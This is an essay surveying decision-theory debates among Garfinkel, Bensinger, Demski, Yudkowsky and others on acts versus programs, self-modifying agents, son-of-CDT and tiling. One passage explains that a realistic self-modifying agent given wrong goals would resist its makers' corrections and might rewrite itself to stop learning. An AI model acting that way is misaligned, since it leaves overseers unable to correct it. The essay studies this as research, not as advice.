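Discussing Bomb in his 2019 exchange with Bensinger, Garfinkel relied on a principle he called Don't Make Things Worse, on which a decision is not rational if it will definitely make things worse. This principle is close to Guaranteed Payoffs. He also found it natural to expect the correct criterion to satisfy No Self-Effacement, meaning that it should never imply that agents should use a procedure other than the one that follows it.

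These principles conflict when the engineer installs a program that the predictor in Bomb will later examine. A criterion that satisfies Don't Make Things Worse requires the program to take Right if it sees a bomb. But if the criterion also judges the engineer's choice by its expected results, it recommends installing a program that would take Left even after seeing a bomb, which the criterion forbids.

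R_CDT, the claim that rational acts are those expected to cause the best results, satisfies Don't Make Things Worse but is self-effacing. R_UDT, the claim that rational acts are those the best procedure would have chosen, avoids self-effacement here but recommends taking the bomb. Garfinkel considered the bomb the more serious problem and suspected it was the main reason many philosophers find R_UDT implausible. He admitted he had little to offer beyond intuition, but noted that moral philosophers don't usually treat self-effacement as a decisive objection to utilitarianism.

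Bensinger replied that following Don't Make Things Worse as a general policy makes things worse. Causal decision theorists who could rewrite themselves would stop following it, so he saw little reason for them to keep it as a standard. Garfinkel thought this only restated that R_CDT is self-effacing, and he seems right. Bensinger gave a good reason not to run P_CDT, the procedure that always obeys R_CDT. That reason counts against R_CDT only if a correct criterion must recommend its own use, which Garfinkel was questioning.

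Another participant wondered whether any criterion is correct. Arrow's theorem shows that no method of combining voters' rankings can have every property people want, and perhaps the same is true of standards for rational choice. The participant asked what is left to argue about if everyone agrees that CDT never knowingly makes things worse and that UDT is the better general policy.

Garfinkel accepted that there might be no correct criterion, but he didn't think the conflict between the two principles showed this. Someone might believe that maximizing happiness is always right and that torture is always wrong, and then think of a case where only torture would maximize happiness. The natural reaction is to give up one of the two beliefs, not to conclude that no act is right or wrong.

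### Easwaran and Yudkowsky

The philosopher Kenny Easwaran thinks that CDT and FDT can both be right. In a 2026 comment on Schmied's essay, he wrote that CDT and EDT evaluate acts, whereas FDT evaluates algorithms for making decisions. He compared such an algorithm to what the statistician Leonard Savage called the "grand" decision, a single plan for every contingency in one's life. On Easwaran's account, CDT evaluates acts and FDT evaluates algorithms by what they would bring about, while EDT evaluates acts by what they are correlated with. Newcomb problems show that the rational algorithm doesn't always output the rational act, which he considers no stranger than the conflict between act and rule utilitarianism. He said he had been hinting at this point in his academic papers, including a 2025 paper in *Theory and Decision* with Ben Levinstein and Ted Shear.

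Yudkowsky replied that this was a common misunderstanding. FDT keeps the algorithm fixed, rather than swapping it for another, and varies its output, which the agent determines as it decides. This matches Yudkowsky and Soares's formula and the description of FDT in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020).

The correction matters because FDT then answers a question that an agent can ask about its present choice, rather than an engineer's question about which program to build. But this doesn't show that there is only one question. We can ask which output would be best if every computation of the function returned it, and we can also ask which physical act would be best with the prediction held fixed. In Bomb, the answer to the first question is Left and the answer to the second is Right. Easwaran could restate his view with "output" in place of "algorithm" and still hold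 that both answers are correct. To rule this out, Yudkowsky needs a reason why a rational agent should ask only about its output.

Schmied disagreed with Easwaran for a different reason. He said that supporters of FDT and UDT think the act they recommend is itself correct, not an irrational result of a rational algorithm. He agrees with them that the act is correct, but doesn't think they have properly explained why.

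Some critics try to settle the matter by definition. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* stipulates that decision theories are about which decisions are wise, not which dispositions are desirable or how to program an AI. A commenter replied, "you are welcome to define your way to victory." The complaint is fair, because anyone who thinks taking Left is wise could accept the definition without changing their mind.

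### Acts, policies and agents

Cole Wyeth thinks there are three subjects here. In *Action theory is not policy theory is not agent theory*, he orders them from most to least simplified.

| Theory | What it looks for | What the environment can respond to | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action theory | The best act | Acts | CDT |
| Policy theory | The best policy | Acts and the policy behind them | FDT, one version of EDT |
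| Agent theory | The best agent to build | Anything about the agent, including its hardware | Bounded optimality |

Bounded optimality is the computer scientist Stuart Russell's approach of finding the program that would work best on a particular machine. In a sequel, *What makes a theory of intelligence useful*, Wyeth adds that agent theory takes limits on computation into account. Policy theory can't rank programs that share a policy, but agent theory may rank a shorter one higher because it uses less electricity or answers sooner. "The best program" in conclusion (d) could therefore mean the program with the best policy or the best program to run on the available machine. These can differ because the machine may be too slow to compute the best policy's answer in time.

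Wyeth thinks it looks silly to argue about whether CDT or EDT is better, because they make different simplifying assumptions. His advice varies with those assumptions. He would take one box in Newcomb's problem because he might be in the predictor's simulation, but would take both if he knew he wasn't. He thinks someone designing an agent for a world full of such predictors should make it take one box. He expects action theory to work well most of the time in universes like ours, and regards policy theory's assumptions as somewhat arbitrary because they let an environment respond to an agent's policy but not its program.

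Ranking policies instead of acts doesn't always change the result. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that, for agents that make a series of choices, CDT is the same theory whether it evaluates the next act or the whole future policy. In their model, adopting a policy means setting each future act from outside, which gives the agent no extra evidence about anything else. The two versions of EDT differ because learning one's future policy can provide such evidence.

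In MacDermott and colleagues' updateless CDT, by contrast, changing the policy also changes the prediction. So even if we agree to evaluate policies, we still have to decide what else would change if the policy were different.

### Keeping an irrational commitment

Schmied offers a way to follow FDT's advice without calling it rational. Everyone agrees that you should bind yourself in advance to refuse blackmail if you can, and if a predictor would threaten only people who would pay. He proposes generalizing this into a one-time "great commitment" to do whatever it would have been good to have committed yourself to doing. Decision theory would remain the study of rational choice, and what he calls commitment theory would cover how people should force their future selves to be irrational.

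Schmied holds that the great commitment leads to the same choices as FDT in practice, including in Bomb*. He describes a person who has made the commitment and now sees the bomb. They work out that their earlier self would have accepted a one-in-a-trillion-trillion risk of burning to death to avoid hours of cleaning, and they weep and rage at the dead predictor. They reach for the safe box but can't take it, because that would betray their past self, so they take Left and die. Schmied thinks people could become like this, much as someone who resolves to get up early may do so despite not wanting to in the morning.

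Commitment theory rejects (d), because the best commitment leads to an irrational act. It also rejects (c), that an act has no grade separate from its program's. Global CDT rejects both too, but the two theories differ on what to do. A global causal decision theorist who could still take Right would call that the right act and take it. A committed person accepts that Right is the rational choice and takes Left anyway. If the word "rational" is supposed to guide choice, it is hard to see what role it still has when this person chooses.

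Wei Dai raised a similar objection. He didn't want to concede that we should force our future selves to be irrational until we had ruled out a more elegant account, on which we should always do what is rational. He saw finding such an account as a central aim of this kind of decision theory, and thought settling the meaning of "rational" was more important than making the theory's practical advice easier to accept. Schmied replied that rationality might have two aspects, one for choosing and one for keeping commitments. Dai worried that winning people over with a compromise would leave them using the same word for different ideas.

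Schmied doesn't fully believe in the compromise. He says in a footnote that commitment theory isn't his preferred framing, and that it ultimately fails because nobody can avoid the underlying metaphysical questions, such as whether the situation an agent sees is real. Yudkowsky objected on more technical grounds that a CDT agent making such a commitment would become son-of-CDT, which differs from FDT.

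### One standard for the whole agent

Demski states the opposing view most clearly. In his 2019 comments on MacAskill's essay, he wrote that an agent with the best decision procedure should end up following the best policy, and that the best policy should consist of the best actions. He admitted that supporters of FDT often use language that blurs these levels, because they think the levels ought to match. Distinguishing the levels more carefully only makes the argument for matching them clearer. He didn't claim that FDT was the only theory whose levels could match, or that it fully succeeded in matching them.

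In a later essay, Demski argues against the division of labor that Wyeth and MacAskill propose. He describes three stances toward decision theory. From the advice stance, a theorist recommends an act to an agent at a decision-point, which consists of the agent's present beliefs and values and the acts open to it. A decision procedure takes a decision-point and returns an act. From the design stance, we evaluate the whole procedure by putting it into a decision problem. Demski defines a decision problem as a function that takes a decision procedure and returns a payoff and a record of what happened. The function can run the procedure at several decision-points, but it can't read the procedure's code.

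Bomb, with a predictor who forecasts the response to a visible bomb, might look like this. To keep it short, the function returns only the payoff:

```
def bomb(procedure):
    forecast = procedure("bomb in Left")
    if predictor_errs():
        forecast = "Left" if forecast == "Right" else "Right"
    seen = "bomb in Left" if forecast == "Right" else "Left is empty"
    choice = procedure(seen)
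    if choice == "Right": return -100
    return -D if seen == "bomb in Left" else 0
```

From the advice stance, only the call that produces the choice matters, and an agent that sees the bomb should return "Right". From the design stance, the whole procedure matters, because the payoff depends on the forecast as well as the choice. A procedure that returns "Left" on seeing a bomb almost always costs nothing.

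Demski's definition also helps identify problems that make no sense for a particular procedure. He calls a problem calibrated for a procedure if the agent's beliefs at each decision-point match what happens when we run the problem. The smoking lesion, in which people with a certain lesion tend both to smoke and to get cancer, isn't calibrated for an agent that follows CDT and knows it. Such an agent smokes whether or not it has the lesion, so the statistics about other people don't apply to it. Demski thinks it is unfair to give a procedure false beliefs and then blame it for a bad result. But he mentions that David Lewis, a leading defender of CDT, rejected a similar requirement because Lewis wanted decision theory to advise slightly irrational agents too, including those who don't know themselves well.

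Much depends on how strict calibration should be. In the code above, the first call passes the procedure the claim that there is a bomb in Left, but there almost never is one if the procedure takes Left. A looser calibration condition allows this, and Demski says that UDT is then optimal if we also judge procedures by their average payoff. A stricter condition would require the call to report only an apparent bomb, so that the agent could allow for being part of a forecast. This favors theories on which agents update on what they see. Demski prefers the looser condition because it covers more problems, though he suspects that the two might be equally general.

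He also concedes that UDT has a drawback from the design stance. It can find the best procedure for any one problem that meets the looser condition, but no single procedure is best for all of them. The procedure needs a prior, meaning the probabilities before the agent observed anything, and the problem doesn't specify one. CDT and EDT can recommend an act using only the information available at the decision-point, although CDT also needs to know what causes what.

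A causal decision theorist can accept all of this as an account of how to design agents. The average payoff is a good measure of a procedure, but the advice stance was never meant to measure procedures. Demski therefore adds an argument from the naturalist stance, which looks at agents as we find them in the world. On this view, something is an agent because its many parts serve shared purposes, as a shark's skin helps it glide through water and a chinchilla's teeth suit the grass it eats. Good advice to one part shouldn't set it against the others. If a different set of responses would be better as judged from every decision-point, an agent that sticks to its present responses is in conflict with itself.

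This reason to want acts and policies to agree doesn't depend on the identity argument, and premises 1 to 3 couldn't replace it. A household robot might have one routine that switches off the freezer at night to save electricity and another that buys more food each morning to replace what has spoiled. The robot is its program, its acts are the program's outputs, and no other outputs are possible on the same inputs, yet the two routines work against each other. A program that follows CDT whenever it sees the boxes is less obviously defective, but it also satisfies all three premises while its best acts together form a poor policy. Demski would call that a flaw in the program, which it couldn't be if acts and policies agreed automatically in every program.

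Even shared purposes may not require an agent to follow the policy that looked best at the start. Demski suggests that an agent could be uncertain about what it ought to care about, and could then have different aims at different decision-points. In counterfactual mugging, an agent might care only about money in the world that turns out to be real, and treat the result of the coin toss as partly settling its values. Demski would allow such an agent to keep its $100, though he says he hasn't worked out the details.

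## What follows when a program can be rewritten, by its makers or by itself?

If a program's best acts add up to a poor policy, an engineer could rewrite the program, or the program could rewrite itself, which researchers call self-modification. Rewriting is an act with effects, so a criterion for acts applies to it. Judging which program is best therefore also means judging what somebody should do. But the answer can depend on who rewrites the program and when.

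### The designer and the twin

Garfinkel gave an example in his 2019 exchange with Bensinger. Suppose that R_CDT, the causal criterion, is true. An engineer is building two identical AI systems and wants both to succeed. They will play a prisoner's dilemma against each other, with the same payoffs as before. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The engineer's choice of code determines what both systems do, so code that cooperates produces a total of 4, and code that defects produces 2. Under R_CDT, the engineer should therefore build systems that cooperate.

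Now suppose the twins already exist, and one of them can commit itself to a way of deciding. Changing its own code won't change the other's, so the right act under R_CDT is to commit to defecting. The criterion and the game are the same as before, but the twin's act affects only one program, while the engineer's affects both.

Soares and Fallenstein agree that if someone can change one program after the copying and leave the copy alone, they should make that program defect. But when the twin itself decides whether to make the change, its copy is running the same code and facing the same decision, so both will commit to defecting and each will get 1.

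Garfinkel acknowledged that someone could count this against R_CDT. He tentatively thought that the competing criteria seldom differ on what engineers should build, since R_CDT and its updateless rival, R_UDT, both favor systems that take one box. He later became less sure, because the criteria might really differ on cooperation between agents that can't affect each other.

### Games in which the move is a program

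In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which everyone is in the designer's position. Each player submits a program, and the programs read each other's code before acting on the players' behalf. A program equilibrium is a set of programs such that no player could do better by submitting a different one. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player could submit this:

```
def play(my_code, other_code):
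    if other_code == my_code: return "cooperate"
    return "defect"
```

If both players submit it, each gets 2. A player who switches to any other program faces a defector and gets at most 1. A causal decision theorist who expects the other player to submit this program should submit it too, because doing so causes the other program to cooperate. There is also a worse equilibrium, in which both players submit programs that always defect.

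The player's act here is submitting a program, but we can still grade the program's output separately. The other program responds to the code it reads, not to the output, so if a hardware fault turned one program's "cooperate" into "defect", its player would get 3. By CDT's standard, the player was right to submit the program, but the program's output is worse than the alternative.

Comparing code letter by letter is fragile, since one extra space would make two otherwise identical programs defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, studies programs that each cooperate if they can prove that the other will. The argument that they cooperate uses Löb's theorem, which caused the trouble in the five-and-ten problem. Let C be the statement "both programs cooperate". If C has a proof, both programs will find it and cooperate, so C is true.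 By Löb's theorem, C therefore has a proof, and the programs cooperate. Critch's version of the theorem applies to programs with limited time and memory, and the two programs don't have to share any code.

### An agent that names its next policy

The programs in Tennenholtz's games don't change after the players submit them. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, model an agent that can replace its policy at every step. Each action combines an act in the world, such as a chess move, with the name of the policy that will choose the next action. An agent that keeps naming its current policy never changes. The model covers both deliberate rewriting and accidents, such as a Mars rover hitting a rock that damages its computer.

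Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent, which differ in how they evaluate an action:

| Agent | Policy it assumes will choose later acts | Goals it uses to judge the future | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its present one | Those it will have then | Gives itself goals that any outcome satisfies |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present ones | Rewrites itself or not, indifferently |
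| Realistic | The one it names | Its present ones | Makes only harmless changes |

Suppose a chess program discovers a bug that lets it replace its goals by typing a command instead of a move. The hedonistic agent gives itself a goal that counts every position as a perfect success, after which it has no reason to win. The ignorant agent expects its old policy to keep choosing the moves however it changes its code, so it is indifferent between good and bad rewrites and may disable itself by accident. The realistic agent foresees that its successor would play badly and judges this by its present goal of winning, so it leaves its goals alone.

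Their main theorem is that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later switches to will also act optimally by the original goals. An action that rewrites the policy has less value if the new policy would act worse, so an agent that always takes the best action won't make such a rewrite. The theorem covers only situations the agent reaches, so a later policy may respond badly to situations that never arise.

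This result gives only limited support to the view that right acts and good programs agree. The agent gets good successors by evaluating one action at a time, but the proof assumes that what the agent observes doesn't depend on how it has modified itself. Everitt and colleagues consider this mainly a technical assumption, and it is reasonable for a chess program, but it excludes predictors who read the agent's code and fill a box accordingly. In the cases the theorem covers, the best act and the best program would agree anyway.

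The theorem also requires an agent that never chooses a slightly worse action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, consider an agent that may choose any action whose expected value is within ε of the best. If the agent multiplies the value of each successive step by a discount factor γ, a loss that begins far in the future looks small today. The agent may therefore accept a rewrite that does great damage later. In the worst case, the value it has lost, as measured at step t, is:

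ε / γ^(t−1), up to a maximum of 1 / (1 − γ)

With ε at 0.01 and γ at 0.9, the agent can obtain at most 10 from any point onward. The possible loss is 0.01 at the first step, about 1 at the 45th, and all 10 by the 67th. But if the agent chooses perfectly and its goals are wrong by up to 0.01 at each step, the possible loss stays at 0.2. Tětek and colleagues stress that these losses are worst cases.

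Even a perfect realistic agent could be a problem for its makers. If they gave it the wrong goals and tried to correct them, the agent would resist, because the correction is a harmful rewrite when judged by its current goals. If they intended its goals to change as it learned, it might rewrite itself to stop learning.

### Before and after the scan

Suppose a program that follows CDT is about to face Newcomb's problem. At noon, a predictor who is right 99% of the time will scan its code and then either put the million in the opaque box or leave the box empty. The program can rewrite itself to take only that box. Let p be the probability that the box contains the million once the predictor has acted.

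| Time of the rewrite | Value of continuing to two-box | Value of becoming a one-boxer | Gain from rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before noon | $11,000 | $990,000 | $979,000 |
| After noon | $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 | $1,000,000 × p | −$1,000 |

CDT recommends paying up to $979,000 for the chance to rewrite the code before the scan, but paying up to $1,000 to avoid the same rewrite afterward.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a similar reversal in the prisoner's dilemma. An agent that follows CDT has a chance to rewrite itself before someone copies it. Both copies then have a chance to rewrite themselves before they play each other. The agent takes the first chance, because it can cause both future players to cooperate, which will earn it 2 instead of 1. If it misses that chance, each copy will refuse the second one, because by then a rewrite affects only one player.

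The agent wants the same things at both times, but it holds different facts fixed when it works out what would happen, because CDT holds fixed whatever the agent can no longer affect. Soares and Fallenstein use "optimization target" to mean an agent's preferences combined with its method of working out what would happen. A CDT agent's target drifts over time, and CDT itself recommends giving something up to stop the drift.

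### Son-of-CDT

Suppose an agent following CDT could rewrite itself into any program whatever. By CDT's standard, the best program is the one whose future behavior would have the best effects, as judged at the moment of the rewrite. The new program therefore has to keep making its choices from the viewpoint of that moment, however much time has passed. It treats any copy or prediction based on its new code as an effect of the rewrite, and any earlier copy or prediction as fixed. This is son-of-CDT. When it faces Newcomb's problem with an opaque box and a reliable predictor, it amounts to this:

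```
def son_of_cdt(time_of_scan):
    if time_of_scan > TIME_OF_REWRITE: return "take B only"
    return "take both boxes"
```

A program that rewrote itself on Tuesday will take one box if the predictor scanned it on Wednesday, and both boxes if she scanned it on Monday, even if the two cases are otherwise identical.

Bensinger thought this dependence on dates was arbitrary, and he illustrated it with an election. Ten people who think alike must each decide whether to watch a movie at home or vote, and voting is worthwhile only if all ten do it. A woman who adopted son-of-CDT at 20 would count on the others to decide as she does if they came to think alike during a summer together after her 20th birthday, but not if they came to think alike during a shared childhood.

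Garfinkel doubted that she would take either kind of similarity into account, since changing her own way of deciding wouldn't cause her friends to vote. Bensinger replied that an agent can influence later copies of itself. That is true, but it supports his example only if her friends got part of their way of thinking from her after she changed hers.

### An old copy of the code

Son-of-CDT can still be blackmailed in Soares and Fallenstein's retro blackmail problem. The problem modifies their earlier blackmail case, in which a researcher will release a virus only if he is confident that an AI will pay him $100 million to avoid losing $150 million. In the new version, the researcher obtains the AI's original code, and the AI can then rewrite itself before he decides whether to release the virus. He knows this, so he uses the original code to predict whether the AI will rewrite itself.

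Rewriting itself to refuse all such demands looks like the obvious solution. But an agent following CDT regards the researcher's model of it as a separate agent whose choice it can't influence. These are the possible results, in millions of dollars:

| | The model commits itself to refusing | The model doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The AI commits itself to refusing | 0 | −150 |
| The AI doesn't | 0 | −100 |

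If the model commits itself, the researcher won't release the virus, and what the AI does makes no difference. If the model doesn't, he will release it, and an AI that can't pay will lose an extra $50 million. CDT therefore recommends not committing. The researcher foresees this, releases the virus and collects his $100 million. An AI that was certain of what the model would do might pay $49 million to stop someone from installing the commitment.

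The AI and the model run the same code and face the same choice, so the only possible results are those in which both choose the same way. An agent that took this into account would commit itself and lose nothing by doing so.

Rewriting itself earlier wouldn't have helped the CDT agent. Even before the theft, the original code had already been written, and a rewrite couldn't change what someone could predict from it. An updateless version of CDT, which picks a whole policy by its effects, also pays. Only the people who wrote the original code could have solved the problem by CDT's standard, since their choice of code affects both the AI and the model. A maker who accepts R_CDT should therefore install a program that refuses, although R_CDT will never recommend that a finished CDT program turn itself into one.

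Soares and Fallenstein use the case to answer people who think a capable AI could be left to fix its own decision theory. They argue that such a system would have reasons to get better at hitting its present target, but not to replace it with a better one. The argument assumes that someone has the original code, which is plausible because developers routinely keep old versions of their software.

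### Is this an objection to CDT as a criterion?

Bensinger called son-of-CDT the worst of both worlds because it earns less than FDT and also violates Don't Make Things Worse. If a predictor scanned the agent after the rewrite and then filled a transparent box, the agent would take only that box and leave the $1,000 beside it. Bensinger saw no reason why someone who had given up the principle in practice shouldn't switch to UDT altogether.

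Garfinkel replied that "earns less" is ambiguous. By definition, son-of-CDT is the program whose adoption would cause the largest gain. Another program earns more only if we also count what the decision to adopt it would indicate about things that decision doesn't cause, which a supporter of R_CDT has already refused to do. Bensinger suggested comparing the average amounts that agents actually receive. Garfinkel found this puzzling, because even FDT ranks decisions by their expected results, and winning a terrible bet doesn't make it a more rational choice than a good bet that lost.

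The comparison with a lucky gambler doesn't quite answer Bensinger, since luck evens out in an average, whereas in retro blackmail every program that started with CDT loses $100 million and every program that started with FDT loses nothing. But no running program can choose what it started as. Makers have an excellent reason not to install CDT, as R_CDT already implies. The averages show that a CDT program is wrong to refuse the rewrite only if the right act for an agent is whatever a better-designed agent would have done, which is the claim in dispute.

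Garfinkel also denied that son-of-CDT's violations of Don't Make Things Worse refute R_CDT. That argument would also depend on No Self-Effacement, which conflicts with Don't Make Things Worse.

Another participant raised a more modest objection. Many people who find Don't Make Things Worse plausible would find it almost as plausible that a rational *person* never does what will definitely make things worse. An agent that rewrites itself as R_CDT recommends will violate this second principle, so the intuition behind the first doesn't count entirely in R_CDT's favor. Garfinkel answered that his own intuition was about acts. He imagined a pill that would make him willing to detonate a bomb in front of him, and would also make a predictor much more likely to give him a million dollars instead of a bomb. Taking the pill seemed rational to him, and detonating the bomb seemed deeply irrational.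 For people with his intuitions, son-of-CDT is another case in which it is rational to make oneself irrational.

### Does it matter for people?

Yudkowsky objected that Schmied's "great commitment" would turn a CDT agent into son-of-CDT rather than an FDT agent. He added that son-of-CDT loses every precommitment race, in which two parties each try to be the first to commit to a demand so that the other has to give way.

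Schmied had anticipated the first part of this objection in a footnote. The difference matters only if someone predicted your earlier self accurately enough to tell whether you would make the great commitment or adopt FDT. The two are so similar that this would take an extraordinarily detailed prediction, and nobody has been predicting human beings that well. One commenter agreed that the practical effect was small but thought the theory was still affected. A commitment made today might cover only what you learn from now on, so it wouldn't require you to pay in a counterfactual mugging if you already knew how the coin had landed.

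Schmied's reply is convincing for people, but he thought it probably applied to almost all agents in the universe. It is doubtful that it applies to programs, because anyone with last year's version of a program can run it and see what it would have done, whereas nobody has an exact copy of a person from last year.

### If rewriting is an act, who grades it?

Conclusion (c) of the identity argument is that an act can't be graded separately from the program that produced it. If so, a program's decision to rewrite itself must get the same grade as the program.

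This is hard to accept when the program is right to replace itself. Before noon, the CDT program rewrites itself as a one-boxer and gains $979,000. The rewrite is a good act because the old program would have done badly against the predictor. By (c), a good act means a good program, so the old program was good. But it replaced itself because it was worse than the new one.

A defender of (c) could say that the old program was good at choosing its successor and bad at choosing boxes. That seems true, but it grades the program's responses to different inputs separately, which (c) was supposed to rule out. Alternatively, the defender could give the program a single grade according to whether somebody was right to install it. But installing it was also an act, so by (c) that act must share the grade of the procedure the installer followed. If the installer was another program, its grade depends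 on whether somebody was right to install it, and so on.

Conclusion (d), that whatever the best program outputs is right, raises the same question in a different form, because "best" needs a standard. Under CDT's standard, the one-boxing program ranks first before noon and second afterward. Someone could use FDT's standard instead, but an agent has to choose between the standards with the procedure it already has. The critics of act-utilitarianism whom Bales answered described a similar regress, in which people must calculate whether to calculate. Bales could reply that a criterion doesn't require any calculation, but a defender of (c) can't appeal to a criterion for acts that is independent of the procedure.

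One way to stop the regress is to find a procedure that selects itself. If a program selects its own code from all the programs it could become, then asking the question one level up gives the same answer. FDT's supporters hope that their theory has this property, and they criticize CDT for lacking it.

But a procedure can endorse itself without being good. Yudkowsky's alphabetical agent, offered "keep my code" and "rewrite my code", will keep its code because *k* comes before *r*. Son-of-CDT would also have no reason to change, since it judges every later rewrite from the moment when it was the best program to adopt, and it still loses to the retro blackmailer. Self-endorsement is more plausible as a test that a good procedure should pass than as proof that it is good. *Seeking Collaborators*, a description of Demski's research plans, describes it as a severe requirement that can eliminate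 many bad theories if one is convinced that it matters.

### Why trusting a successor is hard

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) introduced "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves. The most straightforward design leads to what they call the Löbian obstacle.

Suppose an agent does something only after proving, from a set of axioms T, that it is safe. It is considering whether to build a faster successor that follows the same rule. The agent might reason as follows:

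1. The successor will do something only if T proves that it is safe.
2. If T proves that something is safe, then it is safe.
3. So whatever the successor does will be safe.

The agent has to prove all three steps from T, but it can't prove the second in general. By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves that this is safe, then it is safe" only for acts that T already proves to be safe. The agent would therefore have to check each of the successor's possible acts in advance, which would defeat the purpose of building a successor that can find good acts more quickly.

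The agent could trust a successor with weaker axioms. If the agent's axioms include the assumption that everything a theory T proves is true, it can approve a successor that relies on T alone. But that successor can approve only one weaker than itself, so each generation can prove less than the one before.

Giving the agent more trust in itself can cause a different failure. *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* describes a procrastination paradox, in which faulty reasoning allows an agent to put off an important task forever. Suppose the agent has to press a button eventually. Each day it concludes that its future self will make sure the button gets pressed, so it doesn't need to press it today. Its future selves reason the same way, so nobody ever presses it.

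Checking rewrites has limits even without Löb's theorem. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) examines systems that accept a change to themselves only after verifying that it is an improvement. The paper relies on a classic result that programmers can write code whose behavior depends on its own description. For example, a proposed rewrite could run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts. The paper concludes that better measures of improvement can't solve this problem by themselves, and that the remedy is to restrict the computation, for instance by limiting evaluation time and considering only finitely many proposals.

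### Tiling with probabilities

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues use probabilities instead of proofs, and say that one agent trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other when given the chance. A set of properties tiles if an agent with those properties trusts its later self. Causal decision theory (CDT) fails this test in Newcomb's problem, because before the predictor scans it, a CDT agent would prefer to change what it will do afterward.

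Supporters of UDT had long expected it to pass this test, but Demski and colleagues knew of no published proof. Their first theorem covers UDT 1.1, a version that chooses an entire policy at once by its expected utility under the agent's original beliefs. They assume that a policy's payoff depends only on its outward behavior. Any policy that includes rewriting then has the same expected payoff as one that looks the same from outside but leaves the program unchanged, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. For example, a robot might use a soldering iron to change its own circuits so that it will one-box tomorrow, but it could instead go through the same motions, change nothing, and one-box anyway.

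The assumption about payoffs is necessary in some form, because an environment could punish agents for not rewriting themselves. Yudkowsky's predictor, who rewards agents for choosing by alphabetical order, violates it, and a UDT agent that will meet her has good reason to rewrite itself. The theorem also implies only that the agent's policy lasts, not necessarily its procedure, because the agent could still replace its code with a different program that behaves the same way.

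Demski and colleagues don't find this result very satisfying, because an agent that has chosen everything in advance never has to trust a later decision. They want tiling results to satisfy Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's Vingean principle, which says such results must allow for successors whose choices the agent can't predict. For example, a chess player can trust a stronger player to find a good move without knowing what it will be.

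The earlier UDT 1.0 comes closer to this, since it chooses one response at a time and may be uncertain about the others. But it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must choose a red or a green button twice, with its memory erased in between, and knows each time which attempt it is on. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing for a mixture. If it assigns probability r to choosing red on the other attempt, then red is worth $5 × r and green is worth $10 × (1 − r), so it will choose red whenever r is above two-thirds. Such an agent has good reason to rewrite itself as UDT 1.1.

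Demski and colleagues therefore assume that no coordination problems of this kind arise. They also assume that each rewrite changes only one response and can't trigger further rewrites. Finally, they assume the agent knows that it will follow UDT 1.0 later, but not what it will choose. Given these and some further assumptions, they prove that the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. This is closer to real trust, because the agent relies on knowing how it will decide.

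One of the further assumptions, "Faith in Joint Argmax", is very strong. The agent's estimate of how well the best option will turn out must be at least as high as it would be if the agent already knew which option it would pick later. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and they call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to weaken the assumption by letting the estimate fall short by an amount that, on average, shrinks to zero as the agent learns.

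A deeper problem is that UDT judges its policies by its initial beliefs, which are close to arbitrary if the agent hasn't had time to think. An agent that judges itself trustworthy by bad initial beliefs may be consistently wrong. Demski and colleagues would like the agent to use later information whenever that is advantageous, and they illustrate this with a version of counterfactual mugging. Omega still asks for $10 on heads or pays $100 on tails, but the coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and Omega first shows the agent some practice tosses.

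- If Omega's forecast concerns an agent that has seen those same tosses, the best policy is to estimate the chance of heads from them, and to pay if it is below 10/11.
- If Omega averages over all the tosses the agent might have seen, the best policy is to pay regardless, as if the coin were fair.

UDT uses the evidence in the first case and ignores it in the second, as it should. Nobody has yet shown how to get the same behavior from an agent whose beliefs change through further thinking rather than new observations.

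MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers, says on its page about Abram Demski that he has since given lower priority to perfecting decision theory and now studies trust between agents that do update on what they learn. He models human scientific and philosophical progress as one learning system and the progress of AI as another, and asks when one should trust the other.
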